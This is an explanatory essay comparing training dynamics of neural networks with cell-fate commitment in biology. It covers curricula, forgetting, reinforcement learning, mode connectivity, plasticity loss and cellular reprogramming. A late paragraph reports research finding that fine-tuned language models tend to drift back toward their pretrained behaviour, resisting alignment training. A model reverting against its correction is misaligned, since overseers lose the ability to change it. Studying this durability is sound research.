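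A curriculum is a planned order for the training examples, often from easy to hard. It changes the surface on a timetable the engineer sets. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens each. Every run used the same pieces of text, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs.

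Elgaar and Amiri fitted one hidden Markov model to all the runs of the smallest network. Under all four data orderings, the network went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. This is what one would expect if every run had to pass through the same stages and a curriculum changed only the pace. However, the method reduced each checkpoint to 14 summary statistics of the weights and sorted the checkpoints into five states, so it could easily miss differences in what the networks learned.

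Grammar tests did show such differences. On average, the verb ordering raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points, while the word-frequency ordering lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points.

Order also affected stability. With random ordering, the loss of the smaller models began to rise again late in training, and their output layers came to depend on a few dominant patterns. The sorted runs largely avoided this dependence. These differences had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million weights, so they may have little relevance to current models.

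The effect of difficulty is also unclear, because the curricula changed the order of subjects too. Sorting by word frequency moved computer code towards the start of training and general web pages towards the end.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a test of whether a curriculum helps only because it postpones the worst data. The researchers took the text that an ordered run had seen before its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled run did better than ordinary random training but worse than the ordered run, so the order itself mattered.

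A good order for the training data probably depends on what the network already knows. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that in Pythia models, difficult texts and texts about science and mathematics contributed less early in training and more later. This fits the earlier example in which the word "dog" first helped a network with "sparrow" and then harmed it.

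### When old data disappear

In continual learning, a network trains on one set of data after another. If it no longer sees the old data, it can lose skills it had learned from them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. (A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem.)

Training on new data alone changes the old loss at the rate

dL_old/dt = −∇L_old · ∇L_new

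Training on the new loss lowers the old loss where their slopes point in similar directions and raises it where they oppose each other. The slope of the old loss is zero at a minimum, so the old loss rises slowly at first as the weights move away. After a small displacement δ, it has risen by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is its matrix of curvatures. Forgetting therefore depends on the direction the weights move as well as the distance. Moving them 1 unit in a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.5 to the old loss, while moving them the same distance in a direction with curvature 0.01 adds only 0.005.

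In larger models, the total change in loss can be surprisingly regular. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, trained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on web text and then on a collection of more specialised knowledge. After the switch, the loss on web text usually rose while the loss on the new text fell. Both losses moved away from the curve of a model that had stayed on web text and towards the curve of one trained only on the new text. The size of the departure followed

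ΔL = B(1 − (1 + ES)^(−β))

Here S is the sum of the learning rates at all steps since the switch, and B, E and β are constants fitted to the data. The change is fast at first and then levels off. With a constant learning rate, Wang and colleagues found nearly the same curve whether the switch came early or late in pretraining. Model size didn't affect it either. After they added a term for the ordinary effects of the learning rate, the formula predicted losses under schedules they had not used in the fit. Mixing some of the old web text into the new data made the departure smaller.

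Longer pretraining lowers the loss but can make a model more easily damaged by later training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights. After both were trained to follow instructions, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better of the two before.

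To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. Noise of a given size did more damage the longer a model had trained. They did not see the fall in test scores in a model with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that the basin around a model gradually widens during pretraining, and suggests that training past the point where the loss stops improving could protect a model from later damage. Differences in model size might explain part of the conflict. For now, a developer can't assume that longer pretraining will better protect a model's existing skills.

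### When the network produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the rewards its actions receive. Training aims to increase the expected reward, which is a fixed function of the weights as long as the environment and the rule for rewards stay the same. The landscape can seem to move because the network acts differently as it improves, and so collects different data. But the expected reward for any setting of the weights already takes into account how the network behaves with those weights.

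Suppose a model answers one question and has a single weight θ, which gives it a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of answering correctly. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). With small gradient steps, the model needs about 108 units of time to go from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, but only about 13 if it starts from p = 0.1. It learns slowly at first because it seldom produces a correct answer to learn from. This long plateau comes from the shape of the reward surface, which stays fixed throughout training. If a teacher supplied the correct answer and the model minimised −log p instead, going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 would take about 5.6 units.

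Learning from its own answers may also help a model keep its old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught language models mathematics, science and tool use, either from example answers or by reinforcement learning. At similar levels of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how much a model's output probabilities on the new task had changed. This change accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the change small because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. But when the image network was trained on labels chosen to require the smallest possible change, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. The advantage of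 reinforcement learning therefore came from how little the trained model's outputs had changed, rather than from the use of rewards.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning and attributed it to training on the model's own outputs. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that a model must train on its own outputs to forget less. They used example answers to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on its old skills.

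This is a strong objection to comparisons that use only one setting for each method, but a weaker one against Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried dozens of settings. Joshi and colleagues also found a task on which using the model's own outputs still helped. After they tuned both methods for questions from the American bar exam, learning from example answers lowered scores on old skills by 9.9 points. A method that used the model's own outputs lowered them by 5.4 points and improved the bar exam score slightly more.

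Both teams looked at how far the weights had moved, and neither found it to be a reliable sign of forgetting. The curvature calculation would lead us to expect this, since a long move in a flat direction can do less harm than a short one in a steep direction.

Some forms of reinforcement learning do have moving targets. They train a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state. In temporal-difference learning, the usual method, the target for one state depends on the network's current prediction for the next state. Consider a game in which state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to a reward of 1 and the end. If V₁ and V₂ are the predictions for the two states, they change at the rates

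dV₁/dt = V₂ − V₁, dV₂/dt = 1 − V₂

Both start at zero. At t = 1, V₂ has reached 0.63, but V₁ is only at 0.26 because its target has been moving. This is a pursuit in the sense of Verd and colleagues. V₁ depends on V₂ but not the reverse, so the system fails the same test that gene circuits usually fail, and no fixed loss has these two rates as its downhill slopes.

In this game, both predictions still reach the correct value. That isn't guaranteed when states share weights. Suppose one weight w gives a prediction of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, all rewards are zero, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The correct value is w = 0. If the network trains only on the move from state 1 to state 2, then

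dw/dt = 0.9(2w) − w = 0.8w

and any error doubles about every 0.87 units of time. This system does have a height function, −0.4w², but its peak is at the correct answer.

Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the targets fixed for a while. DQN, the system that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari games in 2015, calculated its targets with an old copy of the network and replaced the copy every 10,000 updates. Many systems that train language models avoid the problem by not learning a value function. GRPO, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues used, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

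### When a moving landscape still predicts

If a landscape may change in any way, it can fit any path. For example, a weight will follow a chosen path w(t) if the landscape is a bowl of curvature h whose lowest point is always at w + (1/h)dw/dt. We can therefore use a moving landscape to make predictions only if something other than the path determines how the landscape moves.

How closely a weight follows a moving minimum also depends on how fast the minimum moves. Suppose the minimum of a bowl with h = 1 swings smoothly from side to side. If each full swing takes 63 units of time, the weight follows the minimum almost perfectly, and the current surface is a good guide to the weight's position. If each swing takes 0.63 units, the weight moves only a tenth as far as the minimum, and the average surface is the better guide. Training on shuffled data resembles the fast case, because each batch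 has its own surface and is soon replaced by the next. This is why a single loss landscape can describe ordinary training fairly well, apart from the effects of noise.

When the surface changes at an intermediate speed, neither drawing is enough, and predicting the outcome requires the surface's history. The landscape models of stem cells and the neural tube had this problem when they used only the current signals. In supervised training, the engineer has that history, because the data at each step determine the surface. When a network learns a value function, the targets depend on its own weights, so the engineer can't draw the later surfaces without first computing the training run.

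Wang and colleagues' formula works at these intermediate speeds, but it predicts the average loss on a type of text, not which skills survive. They fitted it to loss curves instead of deriving it from a surface, so its success shows that a switch has regular effects, not that the landscape explains them. The flowering study relies more directly on a landscape. One rising age signal, together with weaker production of the flowering proteins in the mutants, explains the order in which all four kinds of plant lost AP2.

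## Whether commitment can be undone in cells and in trained networks

Embryologists test commitment by moving tissue to new surroundings and seeing what it becomes. In newt experiments published in 1918, Hans Spemann took tissue that would normally have formed skin and grafted it where the brain forms. Early in gastrulation, when the embryo is folding into layers, the graft became brain. By the end of gastrulation, the same kind of graft became skin despite its new location, and embryologists call such tissue determined. In 1924, Spemann and Hilde Mangold found a small region that was already determined early on. When grafted, it kept its fate and caused the surrounding tissue to build a second body axis. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that one tissue can signal another to change fate.

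A graft tests a cell's commitment only in the surroundings that the experimenter tries. In 1962, John Gurdon moved nuclei from the gut cells of tadpoles into frog eggs whose own nuclei he had destroyed, and a little over 1% of the eggs grew into feeding tadpoles. The transplanted nuclei in those eggs had kept everything they needed to make a tadpole, even though gut cells never turn into tadpoles in nature.

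"Irreversible" can therefore mean that a return is impossible, that it is difficult, or only that the usual procedure never leads back. A human red blood cell cannot return because it has expelled its nucleus. The gut nucleus could return, though only after many failed transfers, and ordinary development would never have taken it back.

### Four genes and a low yield

In their 2006 experiment, Takahashi and Yamanaka started with 24 genes that they suspected of keeping embryonic stem cells as they are. They put all 24 into mouse fibroblasts, then left out one at a time to see which mattered. Four were enough to reprogram the fibroblasts: Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. When they injected the resulting cells into mice, the cells formed tumours containing tissue from all three layers of the embryo. *Decoding the principle of cell-fate determination for its reverse control* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2024)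 cites the four factors as evidence that a few "master regulators" can change a fate that withstands most other disturbances.

Well under 1% of the treated cells became stem-like. Only a few unusual cells may have been able to change, or every cell may have been able to but rarely did. In 2009, Jacob Hanna and colleagues tested this with populations each grown from a single mouse white blood cell. At first, few of the populations contained stem-like cells. The team kept the four factors switched on, and after 18 weeks more than 90% of the populations contained them.

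Later methods were much faster. In 2013, Yoach Rais and colleagues reported that nearly 100% of cells responded within roughly a week after removal of most of a protein called Mbd3, but another group found that removing it made reprogramming less efficient in some cell types. In 2014, Bruno Di Stefano and colleagues gave B cells, a type of white blood cell, a short pulse of another factor, C/EBPα, before the usual four, and about 95% of the cells responded in a similar time.

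Even a cell that successfully returns to a stem-like state can keep changes made to its DNA as it matured. A mature B cell, for example, has cut pieces out of its DNA to build its antibody genes, and stem-like cells made from it still lack those pieces.

### Climbing the hill or lowering it

Taherian Fard and colleagues mention a disc on which cells can pass from one fate to another without climbing, as an alternative to the usual picture of a ball going back uphill. The disc fits a 1987 experiment in which Harold Weintraub's group used a single gene to turn fibroblasts into muscle cells without taking them through a stem-cell state. Lee and colleagues allow for two other possibilities: the added genes may push the cell over a barrier or reshape the landscape.

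The tilted curve V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½x² + hx can model this reprogramming, with the right-hand valley as the fibroblast, the left-hand valley as the stem cell, and h as the tilt that the added genes supply. Without those genes, the barrier between the valleys is 0.25 high. At h = 0.3, the barrier on the fibroblast side is only about 0.025, so noise carries cells across far more often. Past the threshold of about 0.385, every cell rolls left. When h returns to zero, the cells that have crossed stay on the left and the rest roll back into the right-hand valley.

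Some experiments on mouse fibroblasts used reprogramming factors that could be switched on and off. The factors had to stay on for more than a week before some cells could remain stem-like without them.

The yields help to separate the two accounts. A yield that keeps rising for months suggests that cells are crossing a remaining barrier by chance, while a yield of 95% in a week suggests that very little barrier is left. But part of the dispute is about how to describe the added genes. The experimenter has tilted the surface if we treat the genes' activity as an outside setting, but has moved the ball on an unchanged surface if we count that activity as part of the cell's state.

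### Copying a run partway through

Engineers can run a cleaner version of the embryologists' test because they can copy a network exactly. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps and made two copies. They finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random alterations to the images. They measured the classification error along the straight line between the two finished networks. If the error rose less than 2 percentage points above the average for the two finished networks, they called the network stable from step k.

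| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues copied the larger networks at the start of training, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later have less time to separate, which could have explained the whole trend. The team repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 designs with a full-length training run for every pair of copies, and the results did not change.

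The table uses error on test images. When error was measured on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

*Model Merging* (2026) describes the test as revealing when a run "commits" to a region. The word is fair if it means only that the ordinary randomness of training no longer changes which region the run ends up in. Copies within one region can still differ. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the test and finds that, for copies made late, the loss along the line varies little but the curvature varies more. Noise tends to push SGD away from areas of high curvature, so it may keep two networks apart even when no loss barrier separates them.

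In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order and changed one copy's weights once, to find how large a change would create a loss barrier between them. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start was enough. By 0.5% of the way through training, small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, it took a change about 10% as large as the starting weights. Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably not learned the same solution with the units in a different order.

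The earlier network with two equal inputs shows why the push needed to undo commitment grows during training. Its second chain of three weights, starting at 0.012, outgrew its first, starting at 0.010. Let u₁ be the value of each weight in the first chain and u₂ the value of each weight in the second. Each grows at a rate equal to its own square times the remaining error, so 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays at 16.7. At the start, adding just over 0.002 to each weight in the first chain puts it ahead. By the time u₂ reaches 0.1, u₁ is only 0.0375, and the first chain's weights each need a push of more than 0.06. When u₂ is 0.5, they each need about 0.45.

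The outcome is still reversible if the engineer changes the data so that the two inputs are unrelated and only the first one predicts the target. The first chain, whose weights are now about 0.057, then reaches half strength in about 17 units of time, compared with 99 for a new chain starting at 0.010. If the two inputs stay equal, the loss is already zero and the weights never change, so the network's commitment depends on the data as well as the weights.

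### The same test on language models

In language models, commitment looks more gradual. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, and copied them at several points. Each copy saw the remaining data in a different order. Instead of a barrier, they measured disagreement, as the amount by which a pooled prediction beats the average model. They compared this with the disagreement between models trained separately from the start. If the copies share the first b bytes of a run of T bytes, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

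0.857 (b/T)^0.445

Sharing 0.5% of training removes about 8% of the disagreement between copies, sharing 12.5% removes 34%, and sharing 62.5% removes 70%. The formula has no threshold at which a model commits. At 3% of training, when ResNet-20 had become stable, it gives a reduction of only 18%. The comparison is indirect because the two tests used different kinds of network, but it suggests that a run can settle into a region long before its predictions settle.

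A model can also be more sensitive to small weight changes at some points in training than at others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with about 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At various checkpoints, they changed its weights by about one part in 100,000, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical data. After 1,000 more steps, copies made at step 2,000 differed on the most likely next token 27% of the time, compared with 1% to 1.5% for copies made at step 4,000. In both cases, the two copies' average losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so a loss curve would not have shown the difference. In another run, the most sensitive checkpoint they found was at step 3,500, well past the early period that mattered for image classifiers.

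Longer training does not always make the outcome more settled, either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of MultiBERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint gave the largest barriers between copies. Longer pretraining could also make the outcome less stable in OLMo models fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

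### What early training leaves behind

A "critical period" is a time when missing experience does lasting harm. A kitten with one eye closed for its first few months may never see well with it, whereas an adult cat recovers. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for the same effect in networks. They trained classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, in the worst cases about three times as high. Networks that started with upside-down images recovered almost completely, so the harm seems to come from missing detail rather than from any change of data.

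Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found a milder effect in 2020. They trained one network on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and another on all of it from the start. Both fitted the training data, but the network trained in two stages scored roughly four percentage points lower on new images from CIFAR-10. It did better when they shrank its weights towards zero and added a little noise before the second stage. This resembles reprogramming a cell by moving it back up Waddington's hill, since it returns the network partway to where it started while keeping some of what it has learned.

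A network that loses plasticity becomes worse at learning anything new. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of small tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. With standard training, accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. They prevented the decline by continually replacing a few of the least useful units with fresh random ones.

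The chains of three weights suggest one reason this helps. If all three weights in a chain are exactly zero, their slopes are zero too, so gradient descent can't revive the chain on any data, and only outside interference can. If the weights are small but nonzero, the chain recovers slowly.

Language models lose plasticity too, though the measured effect is small. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. The two smallest models were already getting worse at learning Vietnamese after the first round, while the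 83-million-weight model began to get worse only after the seventh. The largest model improved at first, by more than 1.5%.

Larger models began to lose plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. If the trend continues, a model with a billion weights would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. These estimates extrapolate far from 314 million weights, and two of the eight model sizes fit the trend poorly.

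*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that blending one task into the next reduces the loss of plasticity, and suggests that sudden switches make the loss look worse than it would be in practice. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden switches can't be the only cause. No single measurement they took inside the networks explained the loss in every model. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity without a similar rise in inactive units.

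### Pretrained models that are hard to change

Springer and colleagues found that a billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was no better after instruction training than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as loss of plasticity, which would mean the model was stuck. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models in nearly the opposite way, as changing too readily and losing old skills as they learn. The evidence partly supports both descriptions. The longer-trained model was also worse at following instructions after instruction training, which fits loss of plasticity. But when Springer and colleagues taught OLMo to interpret images instead, the longer-trained model learned the new task just as well and lost more of its old abilities.

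Rofin and colleagues trace the fragility to the learning rate. At the edge of stability, a lower learning rate lets training settle in more sharply curved parts of the loss surface, and developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, curvature stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. The damage from later fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers estimated curvature indirectly and acknowledge that the link may not be causal.

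Several adjustments reduce the damage, which is a good reason not to call it permanent. In four models with about a billion weights each, Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more old skills for the same fit to the new examples. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the sudden switch to instruction data with a gradual change from the old loss to the new one, and longer pretraining then does less harm. Training from the same starting weights to the same final loss can therefore give different results depending on the route. Developers can also prepare during pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues found that pulling the weights more strongly towards zero at that stage made models easier to adapt, even when it left them slightly worse before adaptation.

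Other studies find that fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that training a model towards its own earlier behaviour gave a lower loss than training it towards later behaviour, in every model and dataset tested. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats that paper's explanation that pretraining affects the model more strongly because it uses vastly more data than fine-tuning. However, the two tests used different texts, and some of the gap could arise because the earlier texts were easier to predict. If the effect is real, fine-tuning resembles cell reprogramming that stopped too soon, after which the cells return to their old type.

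### Restoring a saved copy

Engineers can return every weight in a network to its earlier value by loading a saved checkpoint, whatever has happened since. To continue the run, they also need the optimizer's stored values. Liu and colleagues found that small changes to those values alone made two copies of a network diverge about as much as small changes to the weights did. Even with everything restored, rounding differences between computer chips can make the repeated run differ slightly from the original.

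Loading a checkpoint discards everything the network has learned since it was saved, whereas fine-tuning and reprogramming are meant to change one thing and keep the rest. The nearest biological equivalent of a checkpoint is a frozen stock of stem cells. A laboratory can thaw them years later, but they are relatives of the cells that went on to differentiate, not an earlier state of those same cells. Reprogramming works on the differentiated cell itself, and the stem-like cell it produces keeps the mutations the original had gathered.
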